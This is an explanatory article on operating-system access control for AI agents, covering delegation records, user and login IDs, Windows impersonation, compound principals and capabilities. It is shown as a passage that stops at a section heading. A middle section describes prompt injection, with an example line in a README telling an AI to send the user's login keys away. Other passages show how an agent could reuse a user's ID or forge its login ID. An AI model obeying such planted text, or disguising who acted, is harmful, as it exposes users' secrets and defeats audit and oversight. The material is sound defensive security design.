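# Operating-system access control for AI agents: delegated authority, scope, duration and action logs

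## What an operating system sees when an AI agent acts

Access control is the part of an operating system that determines which programs may read, change or run what a computer stores. The designs in common use go back to the 1960s and 1970s, when many people shared one machine and needed protection from one another. They attach permissions to people's accounts, and any program a person starts receives their account's permissions.

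An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as file edits or commands, and software carries them out. When someone starts an agent in the ordinary way, it gets all the permissions of that person's account, and the operating system attributes its actions to that person. In 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers began to build systems that treat the agent as separate from its user. These systems record whom the agent acts for, limit what it may use and for how long, and keep evidence of what it did. Following a single agent action to the point where the operating system allows or refuses it shows why this requires new mechanisms.

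### From text to system call

A language model produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into work on a user's machine. The agent program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends the prompt to the model. The reply is either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to `README.md`, and the model replies with a call to the `shell` tool. The arguments are the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the directory in which to run it.

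So far nothing has happened to the user's files. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model can only propose a tool call, not execute it. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, executes the call. OpenAI publishes sample code for a simple harness that starts the command as a new process, allows it at most ten seconds, collects whatever it prints and sends the result back to the model. The model then produces another tool call or a final message. This cycle can repeat many times before the user gets a turn, and Bolin says it could involve hundreds of tool calls.

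A process is a running instance of a program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a number (the process ID) and alone controls hardware, files and processes. To read README.md, the `cat` process therefore has to make requests to the kernel, known as system calls. It uses `open` to gain access to the file, `read` to get its contents and `write` to pass them on to the harness. A successful `open` returns a small number, the file descriptor, which the process uses for its later reads and writes. Ritchie and Thompson described these calls in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* in the 1970s, and Linux and macOS still use them.

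The kernel checks permissions at `open`, when it has a process, that process's identity, a file name and a request to read. The prompt, the model's reply and the tool call aren't available to it because they aren't part of the system call.

### User IDs and the nine permission bits

Unix systems give every account a numeric user ID, and each process carries the user ID of the account it runs under. When one process starts another, the child inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*. If Alice, whose user ID is 1000, starts an agent and the agent starts `cat`, both processes run as user 1000. OpenAI's format for tool calls has a field where the model can specify a different user for the command, but the sample harness rejects any call that fills it in, so every command runs under the harness's account.

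Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Three bits apply to the owner, three to members of the group and three to everyone else. In each set, one bit permits reading the file, one writing to it and one executing it (running it as a program). Suppose Alice owns README.md, its group is `docs`, and its bits are `rw-r-----`. Alice may read and write the file, members of `docs` may only read it, and everyone else may do neither. Administrators abbreviate these bits as 640, counting 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute in each set.

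When `cat` tries to open the file, the kernel first checks the directory that contains it. The execute bit on a directory grants permission to search it, and a process without that permission gets the error "Permission denied" before the kernel reaches the file. The kernel then picks one set of the file's permission bits, following the rule in the manual page *path_resolution(7)*. The owner's bits apply if the process's user ID matches the file's owner. Otherwise, the group's bits apply if one of the process's group IDs matches the file's group, and the bits for others apply if neither matches. The kernel uses only that one set, so if Alice removed her own read permission but left that of `docs` in place, she could not read a file that her colleagues could, even if she belonged to `docs` herself.

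| Process | Bits that apply to README.md | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's text editor | `rw-` (owner) | yes | yes |
| Alice's AI agent | `rw-` (owner) | yes | yes |
| A program run by Bob, a member of `docs` | `r--` (group) | yes | no |
| A program run by Carol, who is not a member | `---` (others) | no | no |
| A program run by root | none | yes | yes |

Root, also called the superuser, is the account with user ID 0, and a process that runs as root bypasses these checks. Linux divides root's power into units called capabilities. These have little in common with capabilities in security research, where the word usually means an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its holder to use it. An agent that Alice starts does not run as root, but it may be able to gain root privileges. Ritchie and Thompson describe a tenth bit, set-user-ID, which makes a program run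 with the identity of the file's owner instead of the person who started it. The common `sudo` command relies on this bit to run other commands as root. If Alice has configured `sudo` to work without a password, her agent can use it as freely as she can.

Windows attaches an access control list to each file, stating which principals may do what to it. A principal is any party to which a system assigns permissions or attributes actions. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey whose vocabulary the field still uses, call the principal "the unit of accountability". On an ordinary Unix or Windows desktop that unit is the account, so Alice and an agent running under her account are the same principal.

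### Ambient authority and least privilege

To add a diagram to README.md, the agent needs to read and write one file, perhaps a few more. But it runs as user 1000, who normally also owns Alice's mail, her photographs, her browser's session data and the keys she uses to log in to other computers. The kernel will open any of these for any process with that user ID. Ambient authority is permission that a program has merely because of the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs it.

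It violates the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in the same survey: every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs could be responsible and there is less to audit.

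In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro trace this shortfall in operating systems to access control lists. A list attached to a file has to name the parties it admits, so whoever maintains it has to know those names. This is manageable for people, who come and go slowly, but nearly impossible for processes, which start and stop by the thousand. Systems built on such lists therefore group processes under accounts, and Miller and colleagues knew of none that treated individual processes as separate parties. An administrator can create a special account for one program, as is often done for a web server or a database, but every running copy of the program shares that account. Two agents working on different tasks would therefore still have the same permissions.

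People have tolerated this for most desktop software. The kernel would let a text editor that Alice starts read her login keys and delete her photographs. The editor does neither, because its code contains no instructions to do so and Alice picks the files it opens.

### The reference monitor

Engineers still judge mechanisms of this kind by a standard from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed to build the defence around a reference monitor, a component that compares each access a program attempts with a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three criteria:

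- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every access, without exception.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness people can assure.

Anderson applied the criteria to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when working for a user's program, which broke the rule that the monitor must check every access. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have failed the size criterion, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify. Today's general-purpose kernels are far larger, so the Unix permission check fails that criterion too, though ordinary programs can't alter the check or open a file without it.

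With agents, a more important limitation is that the kernel can trace a request to the user's account but no further. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that checking every access also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Anderson's requirement was that a program do only what its user is authorised to do. An agent that opens Alice's login keys when it is supposed to be drawing a diagram fully meets that requirement. Even a flawless reference monitor would allow this if it had only user IDs to compare.

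### Prompt injection and predictability

The contents of README.md go back into the prompt and affect the model's next action, so text written by an outsider can influence what the agent does. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, document or email so that an agent reading it will follow them. Nolan (2025) gives the example of a page with text invisible to people that tells the agent to share the user's emails or drain a bank account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script a browser agent loads could carry such an attack.

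Suppose README.md came from a stranger's project and contains a line telling any AI that reads it to send the user's login keys to an address. `cat` prints the line with the rest of the file, the harness adds it to the prompt, and the model may answer with a tool call that does what the line asks. The harness starts the command as user 1000. The kernel compares 1000 with the owner of the key file, finds a match and opens the file, so every check has worked as designed. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents as operating systems, attributes such failures to the model's inability to tell instructions, requests, tool output and file contents apart, combined with the fact that whatever it outputs carries the user's full authority.

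Models have become much better at ignoring such text. In December 2025, Nolan reported that OpenAI expected some attacks of this kind on AI browsers to persist. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports some of the best results since then. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted the attack in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Any single attack is therefore unlikely to succeed, but 2 percent is still worrying for an agent that reads strangers' text all day with its user's full permissions. The tests also measure only the attacks that the testers thought to try.

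Even if nobody attacked it, an agent would be harder to predict than a text editor. The editor's behaviour depends on its code and the keys Alice presses. A harness has fixed code too, but it runs whatever command the model proposes, and the model samples its proposals from probabilities that depend on all the text it is given. The same request can therefore produce different commands on different days. Some will be mistakes, such as a clean-up command run in the wrong directory. Because the `shell` tool accepts any command, the agent can do almost anything user 1000 may do. The editor has the same ambient authority but leaves most of it unused. Many agent products restrict what the agent can do with a sandbox (a restricted environment whose limits are enforced from outside the program running in it) or by asking for the user's approval. These limits are added on top of the permission bits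 and don't change them.

### Questions that the permission bits leave open

Suppose that Alice comes in one morning and finds README.md rewritten. The kernel's entry for the file, which Unix calls the i-node, holds its owner and group, the nine bits, its size and the times of last use and last modification. It has no field for the process that made the change. If Alice could somehow recover that process's credentials, she would find user ID 1000, which is her own. What she wants to know lies elsewhere. A delegation record, meaning data attached to the running agent that states its delegator, scope, duration, approval status and trigger, would cover all but the last of her questions:

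- For whom did the agent act? The delegator, the person or organisation on whose behalf it worked, may have been Alice, or a colleague whose request reached an agent running under her account.
- Within what scope? The bits belong to files and have no connection to a task. Nothing in them separates the file that the agent needed from the thousands it could also open.
- Until when? Permission bits have no expiry date. Saltzer and Schroeder already used access limited to office hours as an example of a rule that standard file permissions cannot express.
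- With whose approval? Another of their examples was a file that changes only if two users agree. If Alice clicked "allow" in the agent's window, the click left no trace in the file's permissions or in the user ID of the process.
- On what trigger? The kernel keeps the number of the parent process, which here is the harness, whether the run began with a command that Alice typed, a nightly schedule or a message from another agent.
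- With what proof? The harness may have kept a transcript, but it wrote the transcript as user 1000, and any process that runs as user 1000 can normally rewrite it, including one that the agent itself started.

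## Recording whom the agent acts for

Whoever installs an agent usually runs it under the user's own account, a service account shared by many people's agents, or a separate account created for the agent. Suppose Alice's agent adds its diagram to README.md. Whichever account it uses, the file's i-node doesn't record who made the change, but an administrator can configure Linux to write an audit entry for every change to the file, with the IDs of the process that made it.

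| Account the agent runs under | User ID in the audit entry | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's own | 1000 (`alice`) | Whether Alice or her agent changed the file |
| A shared service account | 990 (`agents`) | Which agent made the change, and for which person |
| A separate, unrelated account | 1007 (`drafter`) | Who was behind `drafter` |

### What each account loses

Running the agent as Alice takes the least work because it can already open everything it needs. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this impersonation. It gives the example of a night club that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the member can't later exclude the friend without changing it for both of them, and the club can't tell which of them came in. The report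 uses "delegation" only when the owner can revoke the helper's permission separately and the system can tell which accesses were the helper's.

A service account separates agents from people but not from one another. It also needs access to every file that any of its users might want changed. If the service can write to both Alice's and Bob's files, Bob can ask it to overwrite Alice's README.md, which he only has permission to read. A program tricked into using its own authority this way is called a confused deputy.

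If the agent has a separate account, the audit entry identifies it, but the agent may at first lack the permissions it needs. As a member of the group `docs`, `drafter` can read README.md but not write to it. Alice could give the whole group write permission, which would also let Bob write to the file, or add an access control list entry for `drafter` alone. Files that the agent creates belong to `drafter`, not to Alice. Unless somebody has recorded that `drafter` works for Alice, an investigator can trace the number 1007 only to the agent.

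### Real, effective and saved user IDs

A Unix process has more than one user ID, so it might seem able to identify both the agent and the person it acts for. *credentials(7)* describes three relevant IDs. The real user ID determines who owns the process. The effective user ID determines its permissions, although for file access Linux uses a fourth ID, which normally has the same value. The saved user ID keeps a copy of the effective one from when the program started, so the process can switch away from it and back.

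Suppose the agent program belongs to `drafter` and has the set-user-ID bit, so it runs as `drafter`. Alice starts it from her shell, the program in which she types commands:

| Process | Real | Effective | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's shell | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| The agent, just started | 1000 | 1007 | 1007 |
| The agent after switching to Alice's identity | 1000 | 1000 | 1007 |
| The agent after switching back | 1000 | 1007 | 1007 |
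| The agent if Alice starts it through `sudo` | 1007 | 1007 | 1007 |

While the agent runs with an effective ID of 1007 and a real ID of 1000, the kernel has a record of both the agent and Alice. But a process may switch its effective ID to its real ID at any time, and the commands that the agent starts inherit the real ID too. A command planted by an attacker could therefore switch to 1000 and open Alice's login keys. Using the real ID to record the delegator thus also gives the agent all of the delegator's permissions. `sudo` avoids this by normally replacing the real, effective and saved IDs, but then none of them identifies Alice.

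### The Linux login ID

Linux also records a login ID, called `loginuid` in the kernel's code, that stays the same when a user runs `sudo`. It grants no permissions. According to Linux Audit's *audit_setloginuid(3)*, it tracks the account through which a user gained access to the system, and child processes inherit it.

Programs that start sessions for people or scheduled jobs, such as `login`, the remote-login service `sshd` and the scheduler `crond`, set the login user ID using the module described in Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)*. The manual page warns against using the module with `su` or `sudo`, because it would overwrite the original account with the one the user has just switched to.

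If Alice logs in and then starts her agent through `sudo` as `drafter`, every command the agent runs has `drafter`'s user ID, 1007, and Alice's login ID, 1000. The audit entry for README.md contains both, so it identifies the agent and the person who started it. An ordinary Linux system can already record an actor and a delegator for a single write, as long as the agent has its own account and starts from the delegator's login session.

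Other ways of starting an agent break the link. If it runs under Alice's account, both numbers are 1000. A service that starts when the computer boots has no login ID, even when it is handling a request from Alice. If `drafter` schedules a job for the next morning, `crond` starts the job with login ID 1007 instead of Alice's 1000. A nightly job under Alice's own account has login ID 1000 whether or not she remembers setting it up. The kernel also numbers login sessions, which helps distinguish that job from the commands she types during the day, but an agent and a text editor that she starts in the same session share a session number.

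### Windows access tokens and impersonation

When Alice signs in to Windows, the system creates an access token, a kernel object containing her security identifier (the Windows counterpart of a user ID), her groups' identifiers and her privileges. Each program she starts normally receives a copy of the token. When a program tries to open a file, Windows checks the program's token against the file's access control list.

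Services that work for several people can use impersonation, which in Windows means that a thread (one of the sequences of instructions running inside a process) temporarily adopts a client's token. An agent service would handle Alice's request in these steps:

1. The service runs under its own account, and its process has that account's token.
2. Alice's program connects to the service, and one of the service's threads adopts a token that represents her.
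3. The thread opens README.md. Windows checks Alice's permissions and ignores those of the service.
4. The thread drops her token and goes back to the service's own.

The token has one of four levels. At the anonymous level, the service can't identify the client. At the identification level, it can identify the client but can't open files as the client. The impersonation level lets it act as the client on the same computer, and the delegation level lets it do so on other computers too.

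Impersonation prevents the confused deputy from the earlier example, since a thread that has adopted Bob's token can't write to Alice's file. But while a thread has Alice's token, it has all her permissions, and Windows doesn't consider the service's identity when checking access. If an impersonating thread starts another program in the ordinary way, that program gets the service's token, not Alice's. An agent harness that runs each command as a new process would therefore run them all under the service account, unless its developers used a different call that starts a program with a given user's token. Windows has since added separate accounts for agents, which avoid some of these problems.

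### Compound principals

Unix and Windows can both hold two identities for one process, but these mechanisms check permissions against either the helper's identity or the user's. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), Lampson, Abadi and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation developed a theory that treats a combination of the two identities as a principal in its own right. An access control list can then give "Drafter for Alice" permissions that differ from both Drafter's and Alice's.

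In the theory, principals "say" things, such as a request to write a file. A principal A speaks for a principal B, written A ⇒ B, if, whenever A says something, the system may believe that B says it too. An encryption key speaks for its owner, and a member of a group speaks for the group. The relation is transitive, so if a key speaks for Alice and Alice speaks for `docs`, the key speaks for `docs`.

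Alice can create such a link herself. Under Lampson and colleagues' handoff axiom, if Alice says that Drafter ⇒ Alice, the system accepts it. It then treats any statement from Drafter as coming from Alice, and the request no longer shows that Drafter was involved. Starting an agent under one's own account has much the same effect.

Delegation keeps both names. It uses a further operation, quoting: "Drafter | Alice" stands for Drafter saying that Alice says something. A quotation on its own proves nothing, because Drafter could be mistaken or lying. Lampson and colleagues therefore require two statements before the system accepts the compound principal "Drafter for Alice":

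1. Alice says (Drafter | Alice) ⇒ (Drafter for Alice). She thereby authorises Drafter to act on her behalf when it quotes her.
2. Drafter | Alice says the same thing. Drafter thereby accepts the delegation.

Alice and Drafter both have to consent because both contribute authority to the later requests. Drafter has to quote Alice in each request, which keeps it from accidentally using her authority when it is working for someone else.

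Suppose README.md has the following access control list, and a certificate states that Drafter belongs to a group called Assistants.

| Entry | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Alice | read, write |
| Assistants for Alice | read, write |
| Assistants for docs | read |

When Drafter for Alice asks to write, the system looks for an entry that grants writing and that the requester speaks for. The requester and the entry must have the same number of names joined by "for", and each name in the requester must speak for the name in the same position in the entry. The entry "Assistants for Alice" meets both conditions because Drafter speaks for Assistants and Alice speaks for herself, so the system grants the request.

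If Drafter makes the same request for Bob, the check fails because Bob does not speak for Alice. Bob does speak for `docs`, so Drafter for Bob may read the file. The entry "Alice" admits neither Drafter for Alice nor Drafter for Bob, because it has one name and they each have two. An agent therefore does not get access just because its delegator has it. Somebody has to add an entry for agents. This makes the scheme safe by default, but every existing list would need changes before an agent could do anything.

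The check produces a formal proof that the requester speaks for an entry on the list. Lampson and colleagues point out that the system can write this proof to its audit trail as a complete account of what access it granted and why. For Alice's file, the proof would contain her delegation to Drafter and Drafter's membership of Assistants.

Alice can delegate only part of her authority by first adopting a role. She then delegates as "Alice as Editor", a weaker principal than Alice. This requires somebody to define a role for each kind of task and add it to the relevant access-control lists. Howell and Kotz later extended the theory in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains* so that a delegation can contain its own restrictions, and they report that this simplifies the lists.

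### Taos

*Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes a system that implemented much of this theory. Taos ran on Digital's Firefly workstations and could run most Unix programs. Nearly 80 researchers and administrative staff used its authentication system daily for a year.

Taos treated even a login as a delegation. When Bob logged in to a workstation WS, his requests came from "WS for Bob", because a user can't make a request without involving the machine and its operating system. Programs could also delegate to each other. A process with authority for Alice could call `Delegate`, naming Drafter, and send the result to a process with authority for Drafter. That process then called `Claim` and received an authority for "Drafter for Alice". If Alice's process later withdrew the delegation or ended, the claimed authority stopped working within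 30 minutes.

These operations were slow on the Firefly, whose processors each ran at about 2.5 million instructions per second. Delegating to a user on another machine took 671 milliseconds, and a server took 276 milliseconds to check the first request made under a delegation, after which it reused the result. Current processors are thousands of times faster, so speed is no longer an obstacle.

The year of use is weaker evidence for general delegation, the feature that matters most to agents. The main application, a distributed file system called Echo, used every security feature in the paper except general delegation, which is set up with `Delegate` and `Claim`. Many existing programs were also written for simple user names, so Taos shortened compound names for them, and "WS for Bob" became "Bob". By the same rule "Drafter for Alice" would become "Alice", and a program that stored only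 the short name would have no record of the agent. Wobber and colleagues call the rules for shortening names somewhat ad hoc. Adding compound names to Windows or Linux would cause the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since decades of software were written for one user per process.

### The five-part delegation record

The 2026 essay *Delegation as an OS Primitive* proposes that operating systems keep a five-part record for agents: actor, delegator, scope, confirmation state and provenance. It argues that this requires a new primitive, a basic building block that the kernel provides, like processes and files. The middle column below shows values the record could contain for Alice's diagram, and the last column shows the closest thing that Linux already stores.

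| Part | Example | Closest existing data in Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Drafter, run 42 | User ID and process ID |
| Delegator | Alice | Login ID, if the agent started from her login session |
| Scope | Read and write README.md | All permissions of the agent's account |
| Confirmation state | Alice approved the change | None |
| Provenance | A command that Alice typed | Parent process ID and login session number |

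The actor part needs an identifier that the system never reuses. Linux reuses process IDs, so the ID in an old audit entry may since have belonged to many other programs. Provenance covers the trigger, but the five parts include no separate field for duration.

Bucci and colleagues give an example of why it matters who prompted an action, even when no agent is involved. Bob asks Alice to let Carol read a file, and Alice adds Carol to the access control list. The Linux log shows that Alice made the change but not that Bob asked for it. If Carol misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice has no record of whom to hold responsible. An agent could make many such changes in an hour, at the request of people and other agents.

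### Whether a linked account is enough

A sceptic can reply that none of this needs a new kernel feature. An administrator can create one account for each pair of person and agent, such as `alice-drafter`, and record its link to Alice in a table the agent can't change. Access control lists already accept such accounts, and audit entries already contain their user IDs. Anyone investigating a change to README.md can look up the ID in the table and identify both Alice and the agent.

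This reply is convincing for the actor and the delegator. The entry `alice-drafter` on an access control list identifies the same actor and delegator as "Drafter for Alice", and programs that expect one user name keep working. Eighty people with five agents each would need 400 accounts, which software can easily create. Linux can also assign a temporary user ID to a service when it starts and release it when it stops, which would give each run of an agent its own number. The table would then have to record which run had each number and when, because Linux would eventually reuse the numbers.

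The approach works less well for facts that change while the agent runs. Suppose Alice approves a change to README.md at 9:14, and at 9:15 the same agent changes a second file without asking her. Both audit entries contain the number of `alice-drafter`. An investigator has to match the log against a separate record of approvals, using times and file names, to find out which change she approved. This matching becomes unreliable when several commands run at once. Identifying the trigger is similarly difficult if one long-running agent handles both Alice's commands and a nightly schedule. A trusted program could start every command under a fresh account and record the approval and trigger for each, but the account number would then only identify an entry in that separate record.

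A field in the kernel would avoid the matching, because the kernel could copy the current value into each audit entry as it writes it. The kernel already does this with the login ID, which child processes inherit and which is separate from the account that determines permissions. A reference to a delegation record could work the same way. Wobber and colleagues faced a similar choice in Taos. They said each application could have included their design as a library, but they put it in the operating system so that identities would mean the same thing everywhere and child processes could easily inherit authority. This added nothing new to trust, since everyone already had to trust the operating system.

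Systems built on capabilities, in the security-research sense, still need a field recording whom the agent acts for, because a capability shows only what its holder may do. In *Delegated Subject Context*, a design proposal for the small operating system capos, a capability gives authority to call a service, while the calling process's session identifies the caller. Passing a capability to another session does not let the new holder act in the first user's name, and the project has left that function for later.

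The essay is right that current kernels lack a place for the whole record, but an operating system can already record whom an agent acts for by using separate accounts and a protected table. This would be a large improvement on running agents under their users' accounts. The case for a new kernel field rests on recording approvals and triggers, and on handling agents that switch between delegators while they run.

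### Who may write the record

A delegation record is useful as evidence only if the agent can't write or change it. Bucci and colleagues compare a weak record to a piece of paper with the delegator's name on it, taped to the agent's back. They want the information to be impossible to forge or lose, and out of the agent's reach. If an agent runs under a user's account and that account is allowed to write delegation records, the agent can write them too.

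Taos guarded against forgery in two ways. It kept Bob's secret key in memory only long enough to sign the login certificate, so programs that ran later could not use it to sign new delegations in his name. It also never gave processes the credentials themselves, and each process instead referred to an authority by a number. Wobber and colleagues (1993) report, in an earlier version of their paper, that the kernel added the calling process's tag to every request that used one of these numbers. The authentication component then checked whether that process was on the list of owners, so a process could not use another's authority by guessing or copying its number. Taos never reused a process tag.

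Linux gives the login ID weaker protection by default. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, a process needs no permission to set the ID if it is still unset, but changing it afterwards requires `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL`, one of root's privileges. This protects the login ID of an agent that Alice starts from her session, because the ID is already set. But an agent service that starts at boot has no login ID, so it could set Alice's ID as its own and attribute its later actions to her. To prevent this, a trusted program has to set the ID before it starts the agent.

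The kernel's developers have argued over whether even root should be able to change the login ID. Paris (2011), in a patch headed *audit*, proposed letting processes set it only once, at login. This had been impractical because a service such as `sshd`, when restarted by hand, inherited the administrator's login ID and had to replace it for the next person who logged in. The service manager systemd avoided this by restarting services itself, with no login ID. But some administrators still started services by hand, particularly inside containers (isolated environments that share the computer's kernel), and found that nobody could log in under the restriction.

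In 2013 Paris proposed letting privileged processes clear their login ID. In the discussion *audit*, Grubb (2013) objected that such a process could then take on another ID and act in another user's name. The log would record the switch only if nobody had filtered out or erased the entry. Grubb wanted an ID that nobody could change, which would also carry more weight in court. Paris (2013) replied, under the heading *audit*, that this protection was illusory because a process with the same privilege could turn auditing off. An administrator who had locked the audit settings to prevent this could also lock the login ID.

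Linux now offers such a lock, documented in Linux Audit's *audit_set_loginuid_immutable(3)*. Paris's point applies to any delegation record. Locking one field achieves little if the agent can gain enough privilege to disable the system that stores it. An agent that can use `sudo` without a password may have that privilege.

A sound design for agents would combine these protections. Alice would ask a separate, trusted launcher to start the agent and confirm the request in a way that programs under her account can't imitate, for example by touching a hardware security key. The launcher would write the record and start the agent under its own account. The kernel would pass the record on to every child process and prevent any of them from changing it. Schedulers and other services that start programs on request would have to pass it on too, or the agent could lose the record of its delegator,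 as `drafter` did with `crond`.

When an agent serves several people, the launcher can't know in advance whose request it will handle next, so the harness has to tell the kernel when it switches from Alice to Bob. The harness should also have to prove that Bob sent a request, as `Claim` required in Taos. Otherwise the record would show only that the harness named Bob, not that Bob had agreed. The model shouldn't supply the name, since a prompt injection could change it. If Alice's agent follows an instruction that a stranger hid in README.md, even a correct record of the delegator will name Alice and omit the stranger, because the agent still acts under Alice's delegation.

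## Limiting which resources and operations the agent may use

A delegation record can limit an agent to reading and writing README.md, but the limit has no effect unless the system blocks other requests. Operating systems can attach such a limit to the file, the program or the running process, and the choice affects how closely the limit can fit a particular task.

### The access matrix

The usual model for comparing these choices is the access matrix, which Lampson introduced in 1971. It is a table with a row for each principal and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the operations that principal may perform on that resource.

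| | README.md | Alice's login keys | Alice's mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Drafter, her agent | read, write | – | – |
| Bob | read | – | – |

A computer with 100 accounts and a million files would need a matrix of 100 million cells, so real systems store only the filled ones. An access control list stores a column of the matrix with its resource. For example, the list for README.md gives access to Alice, Drafter and Bob. A capability system stores a row with its holder. Drafter has a single unforgeable reference that identifies README.md and permits Drafter to read and write it. Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces this idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

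With an access control list, a program names a file and the kernel checks whether the program's account may access it. A capability is a reference that itself grants access, so the kernel needs no list when a program presents one. Unix file descriptors work a little like capabilities once a file is open. A process can pass an open descriptor to another process that could not have opened the file itself.

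Suppose the agent's task is to edit README.md in Alice's home directory, which contains 40,000 files. Of the files, 38,000 have the permission bits `rw-r--r--`, a common default that lets everyone read them. The other 2,000, including README.md and her login keys, are closed to other accounts. The home directory is also closed to other accounts, which normally protects everything in it.

| How the agent gets access | Files it can read | Files it can write |
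|---|---|---|
| It runs as Alice | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| It has its own account and an entry on README.md's list | 38,001 | 1 |
| It has only a capability for README.md | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the agent's account needs search permission on the home directory to reach README.md, and once Alice grants it, the agent can also read the 38,000 files with loose permissions. She can tighten them all with one command, but new files will have the loose default unless she changes that too. An agent that holds a capability starts with no other access, so it can't read files Alice forgot about.

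In practice the last row is too strict, because the agent also has to read the programs it runs and their libraries. Many tools, including `sed -i`, edit a file by writing a new copy in the same directory and renaming it over the original. That requires permission to create and remove files in the directory, which a capability for README.md alone doesn't give.

Several operating systems use capabilities. Capsicum adds them to FreeBSD, a Unix system. A process opens what it needs and calls `cap_enter`, after which it can reach files only through descriptors it already has, including descriptors for whole directories. Its children inherit this restriction, and no call lifts it. The seL4 kernel controls access to memory, communication and everything else through capabilities. It has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers used a proof checker to prove that the code implements its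 specification, so it meets Anderson's size criterion. In Google's Fuchsia, a new process has only the references that its creator gave it. The holder of a reference can pass on a copy with fewer rights, which is an example of attenuation.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records about eleven years earlier. The computers had protection similar to that of Unix. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users ran it with the command `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could name a file to receive debugging output.

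Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it made the compiler write them to a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, it gave the compiler a "home files license", which permitted a program to write to any file in its own directory. The same directory held the billing records, `(SYSX)BILL`. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because of the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

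Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory didn't exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users were entitled to write there. It could refuse `(SYSX)BILL`, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence. The company kept adding clauses to its general rule for when a program may open a file, until the rule contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

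The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply to a given file. Tymshare added a system call for "switching hats" between them, so the compiler could open the debugging file with the user's authority and the request for `(SYSX)BILL` would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files.

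In a capability system, the compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not supply one. The Unix shell does something similar when a user types `fort > debug.txt`. The shell opens `debug.txt` with the user's own permissions and passes the compiler a descriptor, so the compiler never handles the file name.

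*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) finds that common agent frameworks, by default, treat making a tool available to a model as permission to use it. This repeats the mistake made at Tymshare, where a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file overwrote it because a user gave that file's name as the destination for output. Similarly, if a model with a payment tool reads a stranger's text, the stranger could use that text to make it send a payment.

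### Objections to capabilities

Some critics consider the difference a matter of bookkeeping, since both designs store the same matrix. They would have protected the billing records by giving the compiler a list entry for the statistics file alone. Hardy anticipates this fix and notes that a user could still destroy the statistics by naming `(SYSX)STAT` as the debugging file. Miller and colleagues call the bookkeeping view the equivalence myth. Two systems can permit exactly the same accesses and still differ in whether a program can be tricked into making the wrong one.

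Other objections to capability systems are stronger. An auditor can see who can read a file from one access control list, but in a capability system may have to check every capability holder. Almost all existing software also opens files by name. Hardy reports that in some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms, the combined disadvantages outweighed the gains. Anyone adapting Linux would face that risk.

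Classical capability systems trust the holder to protect its references and pass on no more than necessary. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that nobody should trust an LLM agent in this way, so a component outside the agent has to set its scope. A broad capability also reintroduces the confused deputy problem. If Alice gives her agent one reference for her whole home directory, the agent still has to choose a file by name, and Bucci and colleagues point out that this separation of name and permission made the original attack possible. Giving the agent separate references for README.md and the login keys hardly helps, because a hidden instruction can lead the model to pick the keys.

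A capability also doesn't indicate whether an action belongs to the current task. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) therefore adds a manifest that limits what the task may do. An operation needs a capability and must also fall within the manifest's limits. For agents, then, the main advantage of capabilities is that a process starts with no access and somebody has to add each resource deliberately. Access control lists can produce the same result, but only if every default on the system is strict.

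### Mandatory access control

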